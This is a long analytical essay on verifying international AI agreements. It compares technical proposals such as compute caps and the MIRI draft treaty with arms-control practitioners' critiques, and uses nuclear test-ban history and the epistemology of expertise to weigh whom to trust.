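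Participants in the Green-Land role-play concluded that an unsupported claim of accident, sent over an incident channel, would not be believed. The sender would need to show how it had tested the system, and the recipient would need to know enough about those tests to judge the claim. An exchange on testing methods, of the kind Bessent described, could help with both. Shanahan's group worked on definitions for years before anyone drafted a standard, so the governments should not expect a credible channel to follow quickly from their announcement.

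The dialogue has so far survived a serious dispute over chips. After allegations that smugglers had brought Nvidia's chips into China, the United States added export controls in the autumn of 2026 and tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. On 4 December China's foreign ministry accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. On the same day, the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 reported in *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami later that month, and quoted a Chinese diplomat who hoped 2027 would be a "year of implementation".

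Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to pass a law requiring exported chips to have location tracking. Inspectors under a compute cap would want much the same feature. If it reaches China as a condition of an American export licence, Beijing will have some reason to see it as a tool of containment, and negotiators may find it harder to propose later as a safeguard for both sides.

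## Have the authors of technical proposals acted on these criticisms?

Governments have not yet negotiated a limit on AI, so the detailed work on one remains in technical proposals. These borrow heavily from arms control. Readers can judge whether the proposers also listened to arms-control practitioners by checking whom each paper cites, interviews or thanks, and which of the practitioners' objections it addresses.

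### What the early studies borrowed

Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, studied nuclear verification systems because he could find no close study of them as a guide for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) covers the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American–Soviet arms limits and the test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, though some weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but as far as is publicly known, none succeeded before leaving it.

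Baker relied partly on Gottemoeller's account of New START for details of the negotiating politics that a treaty's text doesn't reveal. The American armed services had complained about the cost of inspections and the interruptions to their work, so the negotiators merged the many types of inspection in START I into two. They also dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. They included an exchange of data from missile test flights because some senators insisted on it, although Gottemoeller thought the new system no longer needed it.

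Baker concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers developed private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and if governments started with a limited system that they could strengthen later. Starting with a limited system is close to Gottemoeller's "stepwise" advice, and inspectors had likewise visited intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones. But governments greatly strengthened nuclear safeguards only after Iraq had come close to a bomb despite inspections, and people who fear a runaway AI system doubt that there would be time to learn from a similar scare.

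On secrecy, Baker reasoned that if Washington and Moscow could tell each other where their nuclear weapons were based, governments could accept disclosing the locations of data centres. Ford's objection, two years later, was about what inspectors would see inside the systems. Baker's comparison doesn't answer it, and he left that problem to inspection methods he hoped others would develop.

Akash Wasil and three co-authors took a broader and shallower approach the following year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods, each with a precedent and a way to evade it. The precedent for whistleblowers is an American programme for reporting securities fraud, under which three people shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. Chips that report forbidden uses have a precedent in Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when their owners were mining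 cryptocurrency.

Wasil and his co-authors informally interviewed experts in technical AI governance rather than practitioners. They wanted verification to give "early and reliable" warning, before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Their closest link to a practitioner is a footnote about a 1946 American report on atomic energy, which Dean Acheson helped to produce and which had discussed the same idea. Nitze applied a similar test to the INF Treaty in 1988. The paper leaves enforcement and the powers of any international agency to later research.

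A companion paper, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), took up some of that work by studying five security agreements and what happened when members broke them. Besides the nuclear and chemical cases that Wasil also used in his essay on the IAEA, it covered the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. The arrangement makes decisions by consensus, and critics have accused Russia of using that rule to block updates to the control lists. Wasil and colleagues also noted that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. Ford's account of that failure stressed the spread of civilian equipment instead.

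### The verification reports of 2025

Baker and colleagues had the resources for a more systematic study. They reworked their IAEA framework until it was logically complete and simple enough to use. They then scored the verification methods for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and speed of installation, and tried to defeat each one. To validate their findings, they interviewed 18 "subject-matter experts", a term that could cover former inspectors but could equally mean chip designers.

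In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024, released more widely in June 2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. This is a reasonable substitution from an engineer's point of view, but Ford thought governments would refuse access, so it replaces a technical problem with a diplomatic one. Scher and Thiergart recognise this, since they make their optimism conditional on "significant political will".

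*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concentrates on a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that could stop training above a critical threshold. It refers readers to other work for the diplomatic groundwork. Some of its tools, such as export controls, deny chips to a rival, so they would not require the rival's agreement.

### A complete draft treaty

By November 2025, one group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had drafted a full agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. MIRI is an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such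 a system from being built, possibly for decades.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an already trained model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller run, but above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

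The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the earlier example. The 29,000 chips in that example would reach this limit in a day. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was trained with about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful.

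Some provisions solve problems that negotiators would recognise. The draft counts FLOP as the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats. The separate limit on further training makes it harder to evade the cap by stopping just under it and starting again from the same weights. The draft does not specify whether inspectors should add up several rounds of further training, though they would have to approve each round above 10^22 FLOP. If an outdated threshold created a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body could change it immediately for thirty days, after which the governing council would have to approve the change.

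Scher and colleagues also address the pressure that a compute cap puts on laboratories to find better algorithms. They would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, citing the 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Governments would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 relevant technical staff. None of the practitioners quoted so far asked for anything like this, and the ban would add a second verification problem, harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

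The draft treaty is weaker where it depends on how governments behave. Ford warned that no state would hand over a model's weights. Under Article IV, a government must give the technical body copies of a model on request, during and after any monitored training run. Under Article X, the body must pass all the information it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Yet under Article XIII, no party is to gain access to another's models without the owner's consent, a contradiction that government lawyers would probably notice quickly. A leak would do less harm than Ford feared, because the treaty bans large models and the weights would therefore belong to fairly small ones.

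The inspection rules have a similar gap. Scher and colleagues model their draft's challenge inspections, which a member state can request at short notice, on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members cannot refuse one, as Wasil and colleagues point out. But the draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council for each inspection, and the Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, but the veto could make that quota useless, a problem William Foster warned of in the test-ban talks.

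A finding of violation would also need consensus. If the Council is deadlocked or too slow, Article XII lets any member act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That member can use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This gives the agreement the means of enforcement that Wasil found missing at the IAEA. It might work against a small state, but if China were the suspect, it would mean an American attack on a nuclear power, with only a treaty clause to stop China from retaliating.

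Scher and colleagues also cite the continuous monitoring of missile factories under the INF Treaty as a precedent for permanent checks on data centres. They do not mention that the United States and Russia later gave up continuous monitoring, although Baker had reported this two years earlier. START I also allowed either side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The draft has no such clause, and armed forces whose command systems ran on monitored chips would surely ask for one.

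### Seven criticisms and three texts

Baker's study, the 2024 list of methods and the MIRI draft show how far the proposals have addressed these criticisms. In the table below, "answered" means the text contains a provision or worked-out recommendation on the point, whether or not it would succeed. "Acknowledged" means the text mentions the problem but leaves it open or contradicts itself, and "absent" means the text does not discuss it.

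| Criticism | 2023 nuclear study | 2024 list of methods | 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights | Acknowledged: needs inspection methods nobody has built | Acknowledged: suggests limited access | Acknowledged: articles conflict over copies of models |
| Timely detection | Acknowledged: asks for speed, reports long delays at the IAEA | Acknowledged: sets a standard but no times | Answered: low cap, access within 24 hours, registers every 90 days |
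| Enforcement | Acknowledged: calls verification necessary for it | Acknowledged: left to later research | Answered: sanctions, loss of chips, force |
| Withdrawal | Acknowledged: records North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Absent | Answered: a year's notice and surrender of chips |
| What each side gains | Acknowledged: expects states to accept less cost for AI than for nuclear safety | Acknowledged: relief from a race | Acknowledged: clearer for small states than for the leaders |
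| Domestic ratification | Acknowledged: senators' demands, reluctance to pass new laws | Absent | Absent |
| Order of steps | Answered: limited system first | Acknowledged: lists talks and research for now | Answered: six stages |

The most generous mark in the table is the draft treaty's for timely detection. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need two years to reach the cap, which is a sensible margin. But on the assumptions used earlier, 290 chips could reach it in 100 days. Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The smallest serious violation therefore falls in the range where they are unsure it would be found, and detection would depend on whistleblowers, sales records and intelligence agencies.

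Scher and colleagues' withdrawal clause goes further than those in earlier treaties. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and must remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. A government that wanted to leave would be unlikely to cooperate with this, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that Washington and Beijing could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, but they leave these out of the draft. A party might also shut out inspectors without leaving, as Russia did in 2022. The Council would have to treat that as a violation, and the party could veto the finding if it were a member.

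Smaller states would gain access to chips that outsiders could not buy. The United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. They expect leaders to accept this once they understand the danger, but admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough. Their argument holds only if *B* in the earlier inequality is very large. Someone who shares their fear of extinction will find the bargain obviously worthwhile, while Dodge and Hochberg would see only the surrender of an advantage.

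Several deadlines in the draft run from its entry into force, but no article explains what brings it into force. The commentary discusses how Congress applied the chemical weapons treaty after ratification and how the government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, but not the Senate vote itself. The Council could also amend the agreement for every member by consensus, without a vote by members outside the Council. Senators would probably object to that, because they would not vote on later changes.

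By 2025, technical proposals generally dealt best with matters that can be learned from treaty texts, such as notice periods, inspection quotas and sanctions. They dealt less well with how governments decide what to sign. Of the three texts, only Baker's considers what senators might demand, and he had read a negotiator's account.

Some later designs avoid the difficulty by requiring less. Mark Daley's proposed 2026 agreement would require notice of large training runs but would not forbid declared ones. Drawing on political scientists and the history of the test-ban talks, Daley explains more fully than the MIRI draft why both sides might want the agreement and how inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from secrets. The forum that Altman proposed that year and the American testing body that Hassabis favoured need no treaty with China, so objections about ratification and withdrawal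 hardly apply to them.

### Arms-control specialists turn to AI

In 2026 some arms-control institutions also began to approach the AI companies. On 8 and 9 April the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which William Potter directs, held a conference at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for research that combined DNA from different organisms. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that more than 100 people came from universities, think tanks, governments, American national laboratories and the AI industry. Gottemoeller attended, and the article includes a photograph of her speaking but does not report what she said.

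Shaw and Herzog are scholars at the same center. With Potter, they define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology becomes militarised or hard to restrict. After the conference, its organisers published seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security. Two of them are that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under meaningful human control and that AI developers should help govern risks before they arise. The other five cover human survival, nonproliferation, the use of AI in verification, global inclusion, and disinformation or attacks on sensitive facilities, and none of the seven limits a model's compute or capability.

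This omission reflects a disagreement with those who write technical proposals. Shaw and colleagues think most of the practical work concerns risks between the extremes of human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb with a chatbot. They argue that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions it may influence. Anyone who accepts this will think a cap on training targets the wrong thing. They also think AI is a poor fit for treaties that limit things states can define and monitor, a view close to Ford's.

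Shaw and colleagues do not expect existing forums to fill the gap soon. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft final document, and the conference still failed to agree on a text. They say that several leading AI companies and several governments, none of which they name, support continuing the Asilomar meetings. A second conference is due in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner. Shaw and colleagues want it to include more firms and investors that do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

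Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, made the opposite appeal, to AI researchers. Their position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argues that arms control in its current state is unprepared for advanced AI in weapons and command systems. Their example is the INF Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model is dangerous. Research into the inner workings of neural networks might eventually provide one, but Fujimoto and Benz think its methods are too immature for experts to accept the results as conclusive.

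Fujimoto and Benz also consider the three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Kissinger and Allison described in 2023. Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents to discuss AI arms control within weeks, but Fujimoto and Benz write that the time for it "may not be now" because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, as Jenkins did.

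They give an odd example of arms control for military AI, a proposed system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They define arms control as diplomatic frameworks, but a threat of sabotage needs no diplomacy. Article XII of the MIRI draft also allows sabotage, though under an agreement and subject to review. Practitioners might well object to both, because arms control is usually meant to make such attacks less likely.

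### Influence or resemblance?

Similar ideas cannot show that a practitioner influenced a proposal, because both sides have read the same nuclear history, but a citation or acknowledgement can. By this test, the clearest case among the technical proposals is Baker's use of Gottemoeller on New START. Fujimoto and Benz's use of Kissinger and Allison is the clearest case of a practitioner's judgement on AI itself reaching AI researchers, though their paper proposes research rather than a treaty. Baker and colleagues also adapted an IAEA framework, which shows the influence of an institution. Baker's 2023 study and the list of methods both appeared before Ford's speech in Reykjavik, so they cannot be replies to him.

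The MIRI draft is harder to classify. Its commentary quotes treaties at length, so those texts clearly influenced it, but it quotes no negotiator or inspector. Scher and colleagues thank ten people by name, none of them practitioners discussed here, and "numerous others", some of whom may have experience that the paper doesn't mention. They say their Executive Council emulates the Board of Governors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the board belongs to the IAEA, a small mistake which suggests that nobody who works on safeguards checked the draft closely. The board has 35 members, 22 of them elected, whereas the proposed Council would begin with two.

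The order of steps is the part of the draft that looks most like a response to practitioners. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would declare principles and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two countries would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and give notice of major training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third and fourth stages. Kissinger and Allison, Gottemoeller and Jenkins all recommended gradual approaches, but Scher and colleagues credit the general history of arms control for theirs. They also call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They warn that every delay lets more chips spread and makes verification harder, so the stages may be a reluctant concession to politics.

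The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles the second stage, and the rules on cyberattacks that Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang proposed that month resemble the first. These similarities don't show that anyone in government had read the draft, because Sisson and Jiang had their own dialogue to draw on and hotlines have been a standard proposal since 1963.

Influence among the technical proposers is much easier to trace. Peter Barnett co-wrote the two 2024 papers with Wasil and then the MIRI draft. Scher co-wrote the 2024 report on verification mechanisms and the MIRI draft. Wasil and his co-authors thanked Mauricio Baker for suggesting interviews with employees, an idea that Baker and colleagues also developed. A precedent that appears in several of these papers may therefore have come from a single source. This would help explain why the proposals share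 a weakness in their treatment of domestic politics, though Baker's early paper contained some of the material needed to correct it.

Private advice could change this assessment, but published papers record little of it. For example, Baker listed reluctance to pass new laws among the pressures on negotiators, and an expert reviewer told him that it had not been a significant obstacle. Baker kept the point and noted the disagreement in a footnote, but he did not name the reviewer or give the reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewer had been present at such negotiations.

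## How much should treaty experience count when the subject is AI?

Even if readers knew that Baker's anonymous reviewer had taken part in negotiations, they would still have to decide how far to trust that experience on AI. Having held a post shows competence at that job, but an AI agreement raises questions that none of the jobs in the table of practitioners covered.

### Competence outside one's own field

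In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers who tested the claim found no benefit.

Ballantyne holds that an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized". Whether states could verify a compute cap is one of these questions, because the answer depends on what inspectors could learn from chips, what governments would let them see, and how governments would react to a suspicious result.

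He considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as he thinks is true of astrology. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, which is rare on questions people still debate. The third is that skills from one field carry over to the other. Practitioners who write about AI rely mostly on the third defence, and psychologists have tested whether skills do carry over.

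In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. In a later study, historians and high-school students explained a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. Skill seems to carry over to new problems, but it helps less the more they differ from the problems on which it was learned. This suggests that the skills of officials who have discussed AI with China will carry over to AI agreements better than those of someone who negotiated warhead limits with Russia.

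People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three-quarters gave a number. One pupil explained that adding was what you did in problems like that. Arms-control practitioners face a similar temptation to look for something to count. Counting chips may well be sensible, but the reason has to come from what chips reveal about AI, because the success of counting missiles is not enough to justify it.

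Ballantyne concludes that people who make judgments outside their field should usually acquire the missing expertise or become less confident. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that having the relevant skills and evidence excuses such judgments more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that people justified in making them must also know how and to whom to defer. Ford went some way towards this in Reykjavik by telling his audience that he was not a technologist.

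### Three kinds of claim

Practitioners have direct experience of how states bargain and cheat, which they draw on in claims such as Sullivan's report that Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Practitioners rely on other people's knowledge when they discuss what inspectors could measure in an AI system, as Ford did when he said the features that matter lie deep in a system's code. They have no special authority on how dangerous AI is, so Afina and Lewis's 2023 statement that no hard scientific evidence showed an existential risk is only as strong as the research behind it.

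The most influential claims often combine political and technical judgments. Ford doubts that governments would accept AI inspections because he argues that inspectors would have to see a model's weights or code, and that a government will not hand a rival the equivalent of a working weapon. As a former assistant secretary, he is well placed to judge what a government will hand over. Whether inspectors must see the weights or code is a question for engineers, and Shavit designed his fingerprints so that inspectors would not need to see the weights.

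Ballantyne notes that experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims. Ford, for example, could say that if inspectors have to see the weights, governments will refuse. Shavit could dispute that inspectors have to see the weights and still accept Ford's claim about governments. Many disagreements between practitioners and technical proposers would narrow if both sides wrote this way, because they would see that they were arguing about whether the condition holds.

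### Goldman's tests

Someone who knows neither field still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use:

- the arguments that rival experts make against each other
- the number of other experts who agree with each
- the judgement of people who assess experts, including through degrees and appointments
- the experts' interests and biases
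- their track records

The arguments help little so far, because practitioners and the technical people proposing agreements have hardly debated each other. Appointments help only with the first kind of claim. A president who appoints an assistant secretary for nonproliferation is judging fitness for that job, and there are no experts on AI treaties to appoint.

Agreement among experts looks more useful, since practitioners of different parties and countries doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty. Goldman shows that such agreement counts only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a reader thinks it an even chance that states cannot verify a compute cap, and a practitioner is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The practitioner's opinion raises the probability to 67 per cent. A second practitioner, equally reliable and fully independent,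 raises it to 80 per cent. But if the second would repeat the first's opinion whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 67. Goldman's condition for a second opinion to add anything is

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

Practitioners' views are more independent on some subjects than on others. They read the same few comparisons with nuclear weapons when considering what inspectors could measure in an AI system, and several work at the same institutes. Their sources differ more on how verification fails. Ford learned from deciding whether states had broken their treaties, while Nikolai Sokov, who contributed to the Vienna report, negotiated for Moscow. Both Ford's speech and that report describe judgements about compliance as partly political. Ford and Sokov worked on opposite sides, so they are unlikely to share this view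 merely because one copied the other.

Practitioners may share the same view of everything they learned on the job and still disagree about whether to sign an agreement. The chance of missing a violation is only one of the four quantities in the earlier inequality. As the test-ban example showed, two officials who expect the same amount of cheating and the same chance of missing it may reach opposite decisions if one thinks being cheated would do more harm. With AI, that harm and the gain from an agreement both depend heavily on how dangerous the technology is, a question on which neither official has special standing.

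To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. Altman and Hassabis each proposed oversight that would apply to their own companies, so their proposals deserve the most caution. Practitioners have milder interests. Participants in unofficial talks want the talks to continue, and specialists in nuclear policy gain an audience if AI turns out to resemble their subject.

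Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody has a track record on binding AI agreements. The early history of nuclear verification offers a partial substitute, because the predictions experts made then can now be checked. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and argues that judging experts will not reliably give a novice a better-justified belief.

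### Geneva, 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower first wanted scientists to work out whether anyone could detect a violation. Khrushchev initially refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, but in May he agreed to a meeting of scientists. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of efforts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty, explains that Moscow saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

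The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told the press that his scientists would handle detection as "a purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. About a dozen physicists and seismologists advised the American delegation, but the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

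Underground tests were the hardest to identify. An explosion pushes the ground outwards, so every distant seismograph should register an upward movement first, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations.

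Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He thought this network would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and inspectors would visit the sites of the others. The experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would look like a five-kiloton explosion. Both sides recommended a network based on Penney's plan when the conference ended on 21 August.

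The Western and Soviet experts had not settled who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted one for every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member state.

In October the United States carried out more underground tests, and the results weakened the agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records senior officials' reaction that December. According to an attached report, the signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. A working group of seismologists thought the experts' conclusions about five kilotons applied more nearly to 20. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, called the new data considerably more reliable than the old but warned that further tests might move the estimates in either direction.

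The acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, asked how airtight a control system had to be. A Defense Department official replied that random inspections would protect the United States fairly well. No seismologist could answer Herter's question, because it was about how much risk a government should accept. Participants in the meeting also discussed which disagreement would look best to the public if the talks collapsed.

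The estimates then changed sharply. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* was more cautious, noting that the estimates still had "all the limitations of that small sample" of tests.

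When scientists from the two blocs met again in November 1959, they disagreed about the instruments, which readings to discard, and how an explosion's yield determined its seismic magnitude.

| | Formula | Magnitude at one kiloton | Larger earthquakes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists | M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 25,000 |
| Soviet scientists | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.2 | 3,000 |

In 1958 the conference had assumed 10,000 such earthquakes a year. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found nothing in the official records to suggest that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. An outsider would therefore have learned little from counting how many scientists held each position, because the Americans all took one position and the Soviets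 another.

Goldman's question about interests would have helped more. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, presented the cavity theory with Latter, who opposed a ban. Bethe had good reason to wish the theory false, so his support for it was stronger evidence than Latter's. Later experiments with chemical explosives generally supported the theory, though the effect was smaller than the predicted factor of 300.

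Romney's estimate was too high. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion had turned out to be approximately zero. They also judge that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed far better than its designers expected. No government built it, and the inspection dispute of 1962–63 was partly about the question the experts had left open.

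The scientists in Geneva proposed a method and a network for detecting explosions, and estimated what the network would miss. They lacked data, and Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, complained that they had not discussed deliberate evasion. They had no authority to decide how many missed explosions a government should tolerate. The diplomats could bargain over inspections and vetoes but had no way to tell which side's seismologists were right.

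AI verification is at a similar stage, and Kimpson's test on a single chip is its counterpart to Rainier. Ford's scepticism about measurement may look as dated in fifteen years as Romney's figures do now. But seismologists mostly had to deal with earthquakes, whereas AI inspectors would face operators who could change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the progress of seismology gives only modest grounds for optimism.

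### Technical proposers on diplomacy

The same standard applies to AI researchers who predict how governments will behave. The MIRI draft depends on states keeping their promise not to retaliate and on leaders giving up an advantage. Knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs gives a researcher no special insight into whether either will happen. A former negotiator could judge both better, especially the first.

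Scher and Thiergart were more careful, since they claimed that access can replace missing technology only if there is political will. If Ford's conditional claim also holds, access can replace missing technology only where it exposes little that matters, and elsewhere governments will wait for the technology. Reaching this conclusion takes both engineering and diplomatic expertise.

Technical proposers know more than practitioners about how AI systems behave, which helps them judge the danger. This advantage is limited, because the harm also depends on how companies, armies and governments use the systems, and AI researchers disagree widely about the prospects of harm. None of the proposers has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Goldman's condition on agreement matters for them too, because several of the main proposals share authors.

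Practitioners' engineering claims can be tested sooner than their political ones. If manufacturers start now, it will be clear by 2030 whether the estimate Ansari quoted for developing a compute meter was right. Nobody can check a prediction about how Beijing would respond to an accusation of violating an agreement until one exists.

Ballantyne thinks people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests they never do it alone. An answer is more reasonable to believe if a colleague from the other field has tested it and found it sound. Baker came close to this when he used Gottemoeller's account of New START, though reading a negotiator's account is a weaker check than having a negotiator criticize a draft. Ballantyne also acknowledges that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a colleague represents the field fairly. For example, an American diplomat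 who consulted only American seismologists in late 1959 would have received a unanimous answer that proved much too pessimistic. Negotiators on AI would need to question chip engineers from both countries, preferably together.
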